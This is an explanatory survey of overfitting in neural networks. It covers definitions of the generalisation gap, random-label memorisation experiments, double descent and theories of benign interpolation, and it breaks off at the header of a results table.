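# Overfitting in neural networks that still generalise, and what the train-test gap misses

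## Training error, test error and three meanings of overfitting

In statistics and machine learning, overfitting means fitting a model so closely to one set of data that its predictions on other data suffer. For decades, researchers took a lack of errors on the training data as a sign that a model had probably overfitted. That sign is unreliable for modern neural networks, which engineers often train until they reproduce every label in the training data, including the wrong ones. Many of these networks still classify new data well. Whether they have overfitted depends on the definition, and researchers use at least three.

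A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, such as a picture, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them, the *training set*, and keep the other 10,000 as a *test set*. A neural network is a classifier with very many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the training labels. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*, and a training run may last a hundred epochs or more.

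### Errors on seen and unseen data

*Training error* is the share of training examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. *Population error*, also called true risk, is the probability that it gets a new example wrong when that example is drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Nobody knows the full distribution of the data, so people estimate population error by measuring *test error*, the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong.

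Noisy labels set a minimum population error that no classifier can beat. Suppose that of a hundred people labelling a blurred picture, 85 would call it a cat and 15 a dog. A classifier has to give one answer, and even the best one, "cat", will disagree with the label 15% of the time. Most authors, including Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the term *Bayes optimal classifier* for the one that returns the most probable class for every input. Its population error is the *Bayes error*. *Label noise* covers every label that differs from the most probable class, whether because of a mistake or because the input is ambiguous. A classifier's *excess error* is its population error minus the Bayes error, and is the only part of its error that a better classifier could remove.

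The *generalisation gap*, or train-test gap, is test error minus training error. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write the relation as an identity they cheerfully call tautological: population error equals training error plus the gap. (Names vary here, annoyingly. Hardt and Recht list "excess risk" as another name for the gap, while the thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses "excess" for the distance to the best classifier in a chosen class, which may be well above the Bayes error.)

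Strictly, the gap in that identity is between training error and population error, and test error is only an estimate of population error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, object to treating test error and population error as the same, because doing so can hide noise from the finite test set, repeated use of the same test data, and a change in the distribution. The noise is the easiest of these to quantify. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the n test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that its population error exceeds its test error by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this bound is about 1.2 percentage points.

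The same calculation fails for training error, because training fitted the classifier to those examples. It also fails when a team tries two hundred networks on one test set and keeps the best one, because that network's score is partly luck. Even with a very large test set, test error may not predict the error on future inputs if they come from a different distribution.

### Overfitting as a gap, as harm and as fitted noise

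Many authors use "overfitting" to mean a large gap between training and test error. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses the word this way, and according to *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022), the common practical measure is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on a held-out validation set. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) traces this usage to the statisticians Efron and Tibshirani, who in 1997 defined the amount of overfitting as prediction error minus training error.

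Teaching material more often uses "overfitting" to mean that the model would have predicted better had it fitted the training data less closely. Washington State University's lecture page *Overfitting* formally defines a classifier h as overfitting if the same class of models contains some h′ that makes more errors on the training data and fewer on the whole distribution. The EDS 232 course notes *Training and test errors, and model flexibility* define it by whether a simpler model would have had a lower test error. Taken literally, the lecture page's definition is too broad for neural networks. A large network has settings of its weights that come close to the Bayes optimal classifier, so almost any network that fits noisy labels would count as overfitting because it does worse than a classifier that no known training run would find. It is more useful to compare the network with what the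 same method would have produced by fitting less, for instance by stopping earlier or penalising large weights.

Other authors use "overfitting" to mean fitting noise. Bandeira and colleagues say it happens when a model is so flexible that it fits noise in a finite sample. Under the sharper criterion that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) give in *Deep learning*, a model overfits when its training error is far below the lowest population error that any function could reach. No general rule is right that often, so on a large sample the extra training accuracy must come from matching accidental labels.

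The three kinds of overfitting usually occur together, which is why one word has been used for all of them. But each can occur alone, as some invented examples show.

Suppose a network is trained on a tiny dataset in which every label is correct and unambiguous. Its test error falls at every epoch, and it ends with 0% training error and 30% test error. The gap is 30 points, but there was no noise to fit, and stopping earlier would have given a higher test error.

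If the labels stay clean and the network has much more data, it might have 4.5% training error and 4.8% test error at epoch 50, and 4.0% and 5.0% at the end. The last epochs would then have raised test error by 0.2 points, even though the labels contain no noise and the final gap between training and test error is only one point. Such harm is plausible without noise. Curth simulated noise-free data and predicted each new point from its nearest neighbours among 100 training points. Copying the single nearest neighbour fits the training data perfectly, but averaging several neighbours predicted new points better, because even the nearest neighbour is some distance from the new point.

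As an example of fitted noise alone, suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong in both the training and test sets. A network reproduces every training label, so it has fitted all the noise. Its test error is 1.1%, no higher than at any earlier epoch, so fitting the noise has not made its test error worse. The gap between training and test error is 1.1 percentage points.

The train-test gap can limit how much harm comes from fitting too closely, measured as the test error a less closely fitted version would have avoided. If that version has higher training error, the harm is smaller than the difference between the two versions' gaps. If its gap is also not negative, the harm cannot exceed the closely fitted version's gap, so a small gap rules out large harm of this kind. A small gap does not limit the error from fitting too little.

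### Two networks

Consider a task with a Bayes error of 15%, and two networks whose test errors, for simplicity, equal their population errors.

| | Training error | Test error | Gap | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0% | 16% | 16 points | 1 point |
| Network B | 20% | 21% | 1 point | 6 points |

Anyone who chose between the networks by the gap would take B, which has the smaller gap but makes five more mistakes than A in every hundred new inputs. Network A has a large gap and has fitted noise, since it reproduces all of its training labels and about 15% of them differ from the most probable class. The table doesn't show whether this harmed A, but no method could improve on it by more than one point. By the link above, fitting too closely could account for at most about one of B's six points of excess error. Most of the rest comes from structure in the data that B missed.

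The problem with A's gap applies to every *interpolating* network, meaning one that fits every training label exactly. Its training error is zero, so its gap equals its test error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) pointed this out for the corresponding theoretical quantities in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, and Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) wrote it as "TestError = 0 + TestError" in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that an interpolating classifier's gap equals its population error, which is at least the Bayes error, so more data cannot bring the gap below that level. Even the best possible interpolating network would have a gap of 15 points, compared with A's 16.

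The train-test gap is also redundant in real measurements. Hardt and Recht tabulate results for a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, with and without random cropping of the training images and a penalty on large weights, two common aids to generalisation. Training accuracy was 100% in all four combinations. Test accuracy was 89.05% with both aids, 89.31% with cropping only, 86.03% with the penalty only and 85.75% with neither. Because training error was zero, each network's gap equals its test error, which ranges from 10.69 to 14.25 percentage points.

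Nakkiran and colleagues responded by dropping training error from the comparison. They compared the test error of a network that reuses its training examples with that of an identical network that gets fresh examples at every step. With synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, the first network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the second made a single pass over 5 million. They measured error as one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, rather than as the share of wrong answers. The two test errors usually ended close together, often within 3 percentage points across 500 randomly chosen architectures, even though the gap between training and test error could be large. This comparison isolates the effect of limited data, which the ordinary train-test gap mixes with the effect of label noise.

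### When training error is the larger

The gap can also be negative, often because of how training error is measured. Training software may report the average error over an epoch, including early steps when the weights were worse, or may score the network on cropped and distorted training images that are harder than the clean test images. Measuring the finished classifier on the original training images removes both effects. A small test set can also be easier by chance.

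Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, constructed a case in which a negative gap is a condition of predicting well. Theirs is a regression problem, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference. Each input has one informative coordinate of variance γ and d nuisance coordinates of variance 1. Start with all weights at zero, take a single training example with label 1, and make one step of gradient descent of size η. The new weights are η times the training input, and the errors are:

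- training error = ((γ + d)η − 1)²
- test error = (γη − 1)² + dη²

When γ = 100 and d = 1,000, the step that fits the training example exactly is η = 1/1,100. It leaves a test error of 0.83, only slightly better than always predicting zero, which gives a training error and a test error of 1. The step that minimises test error is ten times larger. It reduces test error to 0.09, but the model now predicts 10 on the training example instead of 1, for a training error of 81. This prediction is too large because the weights on the nuisance coordinates were made from the training example's own values, so the contributions of those coordinates all add up. On a fresh input, the nuisance coordinates are unrelated to the weights, and their contributions mostly cancel.

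Ranade and Sahai call this *benign misfitting* and prove that it persists over a range of training-set sizes for linear predictors built from the training examples. Their setup is a deliberately artificial regression problem, so it's weak evidence about image classifiers. But it does refute the idea that low training error is always a step towards low test error.

### The textbook curve and a disputed name

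Textbooks usually plot both errors against the complexity of the model, such as its number of weights. Training error keeps falling as complexity grows. Test error follows a U, falling while the model learns real structure and then rising as it uses the extra flexibility to fit noise. Textbooks call the left side of the U underfitting and the right side overfitting. The usual justification is a trade-off between bias, the error a rigid model makes regardless of its training sample, and variance, how much a flexible model's predictions change from sample to sample. On the right side, the train-test gap is wide, fitting less would help, and the model is fitting noise. All three meanings of overfitting apply there, so there was little reason to separate them. Hardt and Recht find that the curve bears little resemblance to what practitioners observe. Networks that can fit even random labels often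 predict well on real ones, and test error sometimes falls a second time as models grow, a pattern called double descent.

Curth adds another reason for the mismatch, unrelated to neural networks. Much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs with newly drawn outcomes, and fitting noise always increases that error. Suppose Network A's task has two classes and 15% label noise at every input. A returns the training label for each training image, and a newly drawn label differs from it with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. So A errs on 16% of new images and on 25.5% of its own training images once people relabel them. Curth therefore advises still worrying about perfect fits where training inputs are likely to recur.

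Curth also objects to the phrase "benign overfitting", which a 2020 paper by Bartlett and colleagues popularised for models that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. The paper never defines overfitting precisely, and in practice researchers in this literature use the word to mean interpolation. Because "overfitting" ordinarily implies worse predictions, Curth prefers "benign interpolation", and Sterkenburg and colleagues use her term.

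The case for the new name is good, but one step is weak. Curth assumes that the harm in "overfitting" shows up as a prediction error far above the training error. With noisy labels, every interpolating model has such a gap, including the best possible one. Network A is therefore badly overfitted by Efron and Tibshirani's measure, but also nearly optimal. Ranade and Sahai are more accurate when they say that such models traditionally count as overfitted only because their gap is positive.

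## Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on true labels and again on labels drawn at random. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that networks can fit random labels. Such labels bear no relation to the images, so a network can match them only by memorising each one.

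The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the networks included small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across an image, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no such filters. The small Inception is the 1.6-million-weight network whose results Hardt and Recht tabulate, trained without random cropping or a penalty on large weights. Under the same conditions, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

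| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With the same architecture, size and training settings, the small Inception had a train-test gap of about 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones, where its test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fit 95.20% of a million random labels.

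Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, then in a different way for each image, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They also replaced only some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random classes, and the networks again fitted every training label. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew, so a network can store many wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

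Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, doesn't account for the good results on true labels. Removing all of it from Inception V3 cut test accuracy on ImageNet from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is a large loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Nor does it reliably prevent memorisation. With a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network still matched 91.18% of the random labels. (The small AlexNet did fail to fit random labels under a weight penalty, so regularisation can sometimes stop it.)

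### Why capacity bounds become uninformative

These results matter for theory because the classical explanation of a small gap relies on *capacity*, the ability of a class of functions to fit arbitrary labels. One measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For problems with two labels, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate the three corners of a triangle in every way, but cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Capacity often, but not always, grows with the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension.

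*Rademacher complexity* measures capacity on the actual training inputs. Toss a coin for each of the n inputs to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average over many rounds of tossing:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

If R is near 0, the class can barely do better than chance at matching coin tosses. If R is 1, it can match any sequence. A standard theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every function in the class satisfies

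population error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

A guarantee of this kind is a *uniform convergence* bound, because it covers all the functions at once, including whichever one training selects.

The argument from the experiment has four steps:

1. Such a bound limits the gap only if the functions that training can reach cannot fit arbitrary labels.
2. Training did reach functions that fit random labels on the same images.
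3. The capacity of the reachable class is therefore close to the maximum, with R near 1.
4. The bound then says only that population error is at most about 100%, for true and random labels alike.

The second step rules out the possibility that training reaches only a few simple functions out of the huge range a large network can represent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each one a hidden unit that outputs zero for all earlier inputs. The output weights can then be set one at a time, from left to right, so that each fits a new label without changing the network's output on earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, under a tenth of the number in the networks in the table.

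The theory still holds, but the networks don't meet its condition for a useful guarantee. A bound that covers both the true-label and the random-label run has to allow a 90-point gap, because the random-label run had one. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds under every possible distribution of data. Without that guarantee, a method may still predict well on the distributions people meet in practice. They also report Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiment alone does not rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how decisively a classifier separates the classes.

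Older methods had already shown that good prediction is possible without such a guarantee. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, has infinite VC dimension, yet Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data its error is at most twice the Bayes error. AdaBoost, a 1990s method that combines many simple classifiers in a weighted vote, often kept improving on test data after its training error had reached zero.

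### Counting only the functions that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give two reasons to doubt that the bounds would work even if they ignored functions that training finds only on random labels. The first concerns existing bounds, which use measures of the trained weights' size instead of the number of weights. When a five-layer network was trained on m handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with one example per training step, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so more data made them worse. This problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

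Second, they prove that even the tightest uniform convergence bound can fail. One example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and far more than m noise coordinates. After one training step from zero weights, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct class on every input. As in Ranade and Sahai's regression problem, the contributions of the noise coordinates add up on a training example, here to about 32, and mostly cancel on a new one. The classifier therefore gets almost every new input right.

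Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original, but the noise now subtracts 32 from the correct score, so the original classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover every pairing of a likely dataset with a function trained on any likely dataset, including this classifier, which has 100% error on the reversed dataset and almost no population error. The bound is therefore nearly 1, even when every classifier in the class predicts new data almost perfectly.

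Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on ordinary test points was low and fell as the training set grew.

This result is narrower than the title might suggest. The proof covers only bounds on the gap in both directions and training without explicit regularisation. The data are artificial, and it is only a conjecture that ordinary image classifiers have the same hidden irregularities. Other kinds of bound give useful figures for some large networks. However, the result shows that choosing a small enough class of functions does not always make uniform convergence bounds useful.

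### Double descent in model size

Capacity still affects test error, but the effect can reverse. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern *double descent* in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They found that as a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak occurs at about the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model first fits all its training data.

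Their clearest example is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the weights on that layer's N outputs, called features. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images and, when several fits were perfect, chose the one with the smallest weights. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, test error fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve.

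They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer and all weights trained, using 4,000 images. The loss required ten output numbers per image to match, and the threshold came at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one to make training more reliable. Random starts gave noisier results, but the double descent was still visible. The rule of one weight per output number is only rough. It would require about a billion weights for ImageNet, whereas Inception V3 matched most of the random labels there with about 24 million. (To get a label right, a network only needs the correct output to be the largest.)

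In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the finding to modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a common image classifier, and trained each version on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. When they replaced 5% or more of the training labels with wrong ones, test error peaked near the smallest width that could fit the training set. Adding label noise, training examples or random cropping made the set harder to fit and moved the peak to wider networks.

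Since longer training also helps a network fit more examples, Nakkiran and colleagues defined *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error of about zero (in practice, at most 10%). They hypothesised that raising this complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may increase test error when the two are close. They admit that they cannot specify in advance how close the two must be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, although the hypothesis correctly links several effects that a count of weights would miss.

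### Why error peaks at the threshold

Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose there are n training examples and p independent, normally distributed features, the labels contain noise of variance σ², and training picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights when there are several. A standard calculation gives the average squared error that fitted noise adds on new inputs:

- σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1
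- σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

With 100 examples, noise adds about 1σ² to the error at 50 features, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. Above the threshold of 100 features, it adds 11σ² at 110 and only 0.11σ² at 1,000. Total error also depends on how well the features capture the real pattern.

At the threshold, there is essentially one perfect fit, and it may need very large weights to reproduce the noise. Far beyond the threshold, there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over so many weights that the noise hardly affects a new prediction. In an example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the weight size of a perfect fit, on their scale, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

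Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in deep networks, although they call the mechanism an open question. They found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped considerably near the threshold, as one would expect if each network fitted the noise differently. The explanation also requires training to favour the perfect fits that generalise better, a tendency called implicit bias.

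Label noise should make the peak higher because σ² multiplies both formulas, and in the experiments it does. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet18 had only a plateau near the threshold. But peaks also appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and in machine translation. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the true pattern. If a deterministic rule switched some labels and was too complicated for the network to learn, those labels would act as noise for the network, even though the Bayes error would not change.

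### Training for longer and adding data

Test error can also fall twice within one training run. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s with 20% label noise and found that the pattern depended on the network's size. For small networks that never came close to fitting the data, test error kept falling. For medium-sized networks that only just fitted the data by the end, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was better. For large networks, it fell, rose as they approached a perfect fit, and then fell again. With 10% noise, the final error could be lower than the first minimum, in which case stopping at the first rise would have produced a worse classifier.

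Label noise seems to matter more for double descent over training time than over model size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no second descent over training time in the clean-label settings they tested. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the second descent with 20% wrong labels in another family of image networks. Only networks large enough to pass the interpolation threshold showed it within 4,000 epochs.

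More data can increase test error, because it moves the threshold. In the regression example with 200 features, fitted noise adds about 1σ² to the test error with 100 examples but 21σ² with 190. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in German-to-English translation, where some networks had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. They never saw the effect when they stopped each run at its best point.

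### Whether the second descent is real

Some statisticians think the double descent curve depends on a misleading horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use deep networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves. It first added leaves until a single tree could fit the data, then averaged more and more such trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves or only the number of trees, test error followed a U or levelled off. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

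Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. Up to n features, where n is the number of training examples, each new feature gives the model another number to fit. Beyond n, the smallest-weight solution is equivalent to fitting exactly n numbers to combinations of all the features, and new features only improve those combinations. A second descent can therefore occur even in models that never fit their training data perfectly.

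Curth and colleagues propose replacing the number of parameters with an effective number. In all the methods they studied, a prediction is a weighted sum of the n training labels. The effective number is n times the sum of the squared label weights, averaged over the test inputs. Copying the nearest neighbour's label gives n, while averaging the labels of k neighbours gives n/k. The effective number falls past the peak in test error, and test error plotted against it forms a U again.

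The paper left out deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, partly filled the gap by approximating each training step as a linear change, which let them calculate the label weights for a neural network. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the effective number of parameters past the interpolation threshold fell on test images but kept rising on training images. The method probably takes too much computation to use on very large networks, so what happens in them is still unknown.

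The objection convincingly shows that the number of parameters doesn't measure a network's effective complexity. The second descent is still real, since enlarging a network past the threshold can lower test error. The return of the U-shaped curve is also less surprising than it looks, because with independent label noise, the effective number of parameters is proportional to how much that noise makes predictions vary. That number should therefore fall whenever test error falls because predictions vary less with the noise.

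Double descent is also older than its name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites precedents from 1989 onwards. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has limited practical importance, because common practices such as early stopping usually remove the peak, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find one. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels even when they stopped every run at its best epoch.

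## Why a perfect fit can still predict well

A network with zero training error can behave in almost any way on new inputs. Large networks can fit random labels, so one trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images mixed with many wrongly labelled ones could fit the 50,000 perfectly yet classify new images badly. Ordinary training rarely produces such a network. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin suggest in *Deep learning* that training algorithms select among the perfect fits. The puzzle is which fit they select and why it predicts well.

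For linear regression, mathematicians can answer both parts exactly. For deep networks there are several partial answers, and some of them conflict.

### The smallest weights that fit

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. With more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the set with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, since the difference must not change any training prediction. By Pythagoras, adding such a vector makes the weights longer. If the rows of X are the training inputs and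 y holds the labels, the smallest-norm fit is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this fit predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule, even though it reproduces all the noise in the labels.

Suppose a training set has n = 100 examples. Each label is θ times one useful feature of variance 1, plus independent noise of variance σ². Each input also has d = 10,000 irrelevant features with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, so their variances add up to 1.

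1. Multiply the irrelevant features of two training inputs pairwise and add up the products. The sum is about 1 for an input paired with itself, and only about ±0.01 for two different inputs. The irrelevant features therefore work like a nearly private tag for each example.
2. Suppose the useful feature has weight w. It leaves a residual rᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ on example i, which the irrelevant weights have to supply. The cheapest way is to add up the tags, each multiplied by its own residual. The squared norm of these weights is about Σrᵢ².
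3. The smallest-norm fit therefore minimises w² + Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)², which gives w = Σxᵢyᵢ/(1 + Σxᵢ²). Since Σxᵢ² is about 100, the useful weight is about 100/101 of its proper value, a loss of 1%.
4. At a new input, each of the 100 residuals comes back multiplied by an overlap of only about ±0.01. Together they add a variance of 100 × σ² × 0.0001, which is 1% of the noise variance, or n/d.

Estimating the useful weight from 100 noisy examples adds another 1%, as it would for a method that ignored the irrelevant features. The training error is zero, and the squared error on new data is about 1.02σ², plus a negligible θ²/10,000 from the shrinkage. No method could get below σ² on new data.

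The fitted noise mostly cancels on new inputs, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call such a fit "simple-plus-spiky", a phrase that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss. In Nagarajan and Kolter's case, the simple part is the useful weight, which does the predicting, and the spiky part is the 10,000 small weights that fit the noise.

The fit needs many irrelevant features, as in double descent, but they must also be small. If there were 10,000 of size 0.1, their total variance would be 100, and the useful weight would shrink to 100/200, half its correct value.

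### How much room the noise needs

Bartlett and colleagues state the general conditions in terms of the variances of the data along its uncorrelated directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. They define two *effective ranks* for the directions left over after the k largest:

- rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁
- Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. It marks where the large directions end and the small ones, which can absorb noise, begin. The excess error vanishes as n grows if three ratios go to zero:

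- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small next to n times the largest variance, and the fit barely shrinks the signal
- k*/n, so that there are few large directions compared with examples
- n/R_k*, so that the small directions effectively far outnumber the examples

The last two conditions are also necessary, and the first is nearly so. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*) to the test error. In the example, k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the increase is 2% of σ², consistent with the direct calculation.

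These conditions are strict. If the data have infinitely many directions whose variances fall as 1/(k^α lnᵝ(k+1)), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples. Adding a small, equal amount of variance to every direction can then be enough, even if the variances would otherwise fall exponentially.

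The paper presents this as a clue about deep networks but does not claim that the theorem covers them. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models in their weights, but even then they violate the theorem's assumption of independent components.

### From numbers to classes

Classification tolerates larger errors in the predicted value than regression does, because only the sign of the prediction counts. For example, if the useful feature is +1 or −1 and the label equals it except in a random 15% of cases, where the sign is flipped, the Bayes error is 15%. Written as a regression, the label is 0.7 times the useful feature plus noise of variance 0.51.

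The smallest-norm fit reproduces all 100 labels, including about 15 wrong ones. On a new input, the useful feature contributes about ±0.7 to the score, and the error from everything else has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Only an error of about seven standard deviations would flip the sign. The classifier therefore agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier on practically every new input, and has almost no excess error despite a train-test gap of 15 points.

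The sign of the score can also stay the same when its value is too inaccurate for regression. With irrelevant features of size 0.1, the useful part of the score falls to about 0.35, and the squared error rises by about a quarter of the noise variance. But the rest of the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so the predicted class almost never changes.

The loss usually changes too. Squared error reaches zero only when the model outputs exactly the right label, +1 or −1. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems, keeps falling as the scores grow in the right direction, so the weights never settle at a finite size, and the direction in which they grow matters instead.

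### Large margins

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. This is close to the smallest-norm rule, because the largest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, where regression would require a score of exactly 1.

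A large margin seems desirable because a new input near a training example then gets the same label, though with noisy labels that label may be wrong. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, traces margin theory to attempts to explain AdaBoost, and notes that it was never universally accepted as an explanation. Margin bounds can be useful for perfect fits when the Bayes error is small, but they still assume that training error roughly predicts population error. Belkin thinks that experiments with kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, make such bounds an implausible explanation of why perfect fits to noisy data can predict well.

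For networks, theorists have shown that gradient descent picks the fit with the smallest norm, the largest margin or the smoothest curve in some special settings, mostly very wide networks with one hidden layer. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that none of these results guarantees generalisation when labels are noisy. The results show which fit training chooses, but not why that fit predicts well.

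### Replacing gradient descent with random search

Perhaps gradient descent contributes little to how well these networks predict. If most weight settings that fit the data also predict well, almost any search would find a good one. Chiang and colleagues proposed this *volume hypothesis* in 2022. They drew weights at random until a network fit every training label, and reported that such networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

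Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions turn up far more often than others when the weights are random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews work reporting that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. An untrained network would then already favour simple functions, and training would leave mainly the simple ones that fit the data. Other studies reviewed in the paper found that networks generalised worse when they were changed to weaken this preference.

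Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found it flawed because the result depended on the starting weights. They fitted a small convolutional network to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 perfect fits by each method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random search 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while random search stayed about the same.

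The original starting weights were too large. Once the network fitted the labels, its scores were so large that the loss was nearly flat, so training stopped with small margins. Random search doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of such a network changes the size of the scores but not the predicted class.

Random search cannot handle training sets much larger than 16 images. A random function matches 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries, but 300 ten-class labels only once in 10³⁰⁰. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It moves through weight settings by changing a few weights at a time, and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many weight settings have each combination. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 to make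 this feasible, but some runs still took more than 600 hours.

Their results for the simplest of three networks, trained on MNIST, were:

| Training images | Most common test accuracy among perfect fits | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Lead of gradient descent |
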